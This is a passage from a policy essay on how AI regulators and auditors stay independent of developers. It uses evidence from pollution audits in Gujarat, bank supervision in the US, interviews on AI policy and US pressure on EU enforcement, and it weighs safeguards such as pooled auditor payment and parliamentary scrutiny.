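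Both concerns are reasonable, but they justify only some of the delay. A company needs time to read the evidence and reply, and a legislature may need to see what goes wrong before it writes a detailed rule. Neither benefits when a finished reply waits because the regulator is short of staff. The delay also harms users. X's checkmark misled people throughout the investigation, and EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) called the decision long overdue.

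### The first completed AI Act case

The first completed case will show how long each step takes for an AI model. If the AI Office spends most of the time waiting for the company's documents, heavier penalties for late replies could help. If the longest delay comes after the company has replied, more staff would probably help more.

What the Commission orders will matter as much as how long it takes. Suppose it decides at the end of 2028 that Anthropic failed to isolate its tests properly. An order covering only Mythos 5 would probably protect nobody, because Anthropic would have stopped selling it. An order covering all the company's tests could still prevent an attack if Anthropic had not already fixed the problem, so the Commission would have to check the company's current tests as well as the records from July 2026.

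A settlement within a few months would show that the AI Office can act before a company replaces its model several times, but not that it can win a contested case. To show that, the Commission would have to impose a fine and defend it in court. Other developers could then use the judgment to check their own procedures, even if the model in the case had long been unavailable.

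## Can supervisors and auditors stay independent?

A fast, well-staffed authority can still be too lenient with companies. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter definition, in which a policy must harm the public interest because of the industry's influence. By that definition, an official who takes good advice from a developer is not captured. Ball points out that capture doesn't require corruption.

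*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the companies.

### How supervisors lose their independence

Government testing institutes are the most exposed to pressure over access, because they need the developer's permission to test its models. If Britain's AISI publishes a harsh report, the developer could withhold its next model. Nobody has shown that AISI has softened a report for this reason, but it lost early access to Mythos 5.1, which showed how weak its position is. The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI face the same risk.

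Supervisors who spend years with the same managers may come to see problems as the company does. This is the main danger of continuous supervision, where a permanent team also does much of its work in private. But distance can also cause problems. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that when a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks.

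Some of the people AISI and the EU's AI Office have hired from developers may hope to go back. This risk is especially high at the AI Office because its contract posts last six years at most. Specialists may then need another job, and the companies the office supervises pay best.

Private auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. METR avoids this at Anthropic by taking no payment, though it still depends on the company for access.

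Politics can weaken a supervisor's independence, because a government may want to protect its own AI companies or avoid a trade dispute. The AI Office, for example, is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. Existing regulators and prosecutors can also face political pressure. An elected attorney general may hesitate to sue a large local employer.

### What policy experts reported

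Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Two of them sorted the answers independently and largely agreed.

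| How companies influence policy | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Benefiting from their high status | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Fewer feared it would lead to strict rules that keep out new competitors, although public debate often focuses on that danger. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

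These counts measure how often a subject came up, not how much it changed policy. The interviews also took place before the AI Office opened, so they are better evidence of how companies influence new laws than of how they influence supervisors. Two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gave a stronger warning, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

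Interviews cannot show whether a supervisor treats a company more gently than it should. For that, the best evidence comes from pollution and banking.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

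| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements to check the auditor | Not part of the system | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

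The researchers found the false readings by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the usual system, they did this only near the end of the study and without warning the auditors. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they looked plausible.

The usual fee was too low to pay for a proper audit, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from the selection of more honest firms.

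Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The study also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have started colluding with the engineers who checked them.

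The study gives strong reason not to let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, but it is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for AI. An engineer can check an auditor's report on a factory by measuring the waste water again, but AI has no agreed measure of safety to check an auditor against. Repeating tests would work as a check on a model's scores if each team ran enough attempts, but not as a check on a judgement that a risk is acceptable.

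### Bank supervisors who took turns

A 1994 US law led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so a bank in trouble can't wait for the gentler examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this arrangement to compare how state and federal supervisors rated the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

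Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state supervisors was largest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

The lenient supervisors probably made mistakes here, although the tougher supervisor is not always right. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and banks that state supervisors had treated unusually leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

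State supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, though in an earlier version (2012) they had named capture by the industry as part of the explanation. The study is therefore better evidence of leniency than of capture.

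The study is also limited because its banks were mostly small and all had good ratings at their previous examination. A letter to the economists from the association of state bank supervisors (CSBS, 2012) shows that two of the four worked at Federal Reserve banks, which are on the federal side of the comparison. This calls for some caution, though the fixed schedule left them little room to choose favourable cases.

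The finding suggests that supervisors go easier on companies that matter to their own economy, so a national AI authority would not necessarily be tougher than a state one. The US government may resemble the state bank supervisors, because it wants American AI developers to succeed. The AI Office has a similar reason to go easy on France's Mistral AI, and Ireland's data protection authority supervises many US technology companies that employ people in Ireland.

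A second authority can expose a supervisor's leniency by examining the same company. But Agarwal and colleagues found that bank supervision was more lenient when two supervisors took turns than under the earlier system, in which both examined a bank in every period. If US states and the federal government shared responsibility for supervising AI developers, joint examinations would be a stronger check than alternating ones, though they would need more experts.

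### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's usual system does. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be paid to assess them. Two developers could also meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

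Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring her firm business and keep out rivals. Her criticism is still sound, and some of her proposed remedies, such as disclosing commercial relationships before the work starts, would also bind Schellman.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors have an interest in limiting price competition, but the low fees in Gujarat show that undercutting is a real problem.

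A law can require an audit without ensuring that the auditor is independent. Illinois has ordered audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the profession needed to do them does not yet exist. If only a few firms can do the work, the state will find it hard to disqualify a bad one.

The Accord also has auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so even an honest report may change little. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant.

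### Pressure from Washington

The US government has openly pressed the EU to relax its technology rules. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. After the Commission fined X that December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI as a possible target. A week later, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

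The Commission condemned the visa bans and said its rules apply equally to all companies operating in the EU. In January 2026 it opened its investigation into X over Grok, so the threats did not stop it from starting a new case against an American company. They may still have made officials slower or more cautious, which outsiders can't easily see.

These disputes mostly concerned online platforms, but AI Act cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke similar threats. A visa ban might worry a young AI specialist more than a former commissioner, because many of the best jobs in the field are in California.

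The US government can also pressure a foreign supervisor through the companies, as it did in September 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI.

### Which safeguards would help

Pooled payment and random assignment have the best evidence. An authority could charge developers a fee and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment is harder because there are few qualified groups and they specialise in different subjects. An auditor reassigned from Anthropic to OpenAI would also know a competitor's secrets. A workable version might pick each auditor at random from a short list of teams qualified in the relevant subject. The law would still have to guarantee auditors access, or they would depend on the developer's goodwill.

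**Rotation** is weak on its own. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and 29% of the readings were still false. The next auditor also depended on plants for work. Rotation makes more sense for public supervisors, whose pay does not come from the company. Wills mentions moving bank supervisors to another institution at least every five years. AI supervisors may need to move sooner, but the team loses knowledge of the company with each move.

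**Cooling-off periods** stop supervisors from going straight to work for a company they have supervised. They could also discourage specialists from joining the AI Office, which already struggles to recruit. The authority could reduce that problem by paying people while they wait. If ten specialists earning €120,000 a year left annually, paying each of them for a one-year wait would cost €1.2 million a year. The bank study gives little reason to make cooling-off periods the main safeguard, although the gap between public and private pay is unusually large in AI.

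**Publication rights** make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. A law could let every auditor report which access requests the company refused, as Transluce can at OpenAI, and let a public authority read whatever the company redacts.

**Parliamentary scrutiny** is the best of these safeguards against political pressure. The European Parliament could ask the Commission each year how many evaluations it had done and how many cases it had opened or dropped, broken down by the provider's home country. Members might defend a company from their own country and would not normally see the confidential evidence. But the Commission would have to explain in public why it had dropped a case.

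### A test of independence

Regulators could run a version of the Gujarat experiment on AI auditors. Suppose 15 developers each undergo 20 tests a year that another team can repeat. The authority would randomly assign half of the tests to the developer's own auditor and half to an auditor paid from a pool. A third team would then repeat all 300 tests without knowing the earlier results.

If AI auditors gave false passes at the same rates as the auditors in Gujarat, the developers' own auditors would give about 44 in 150 tests and the pooled auditors about 9 in another 150. Such a gap would be strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects AI audits too. Tests at the same company are likely to have similar results, so 300 tests at 15 companies would be weaker evidence than 300 tests at separate companies.

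Public supervisors need a different comparison, such as having AISI and the EU's planned evaluation centre examine the same model and record their conclusions before seeing each other's. If one was consistently more lenient, later incidents could help show which was right. Political pressure will be the hardest to measure, because nobody can compare penalties until the Commission has handled similar breaches by American and European developers.
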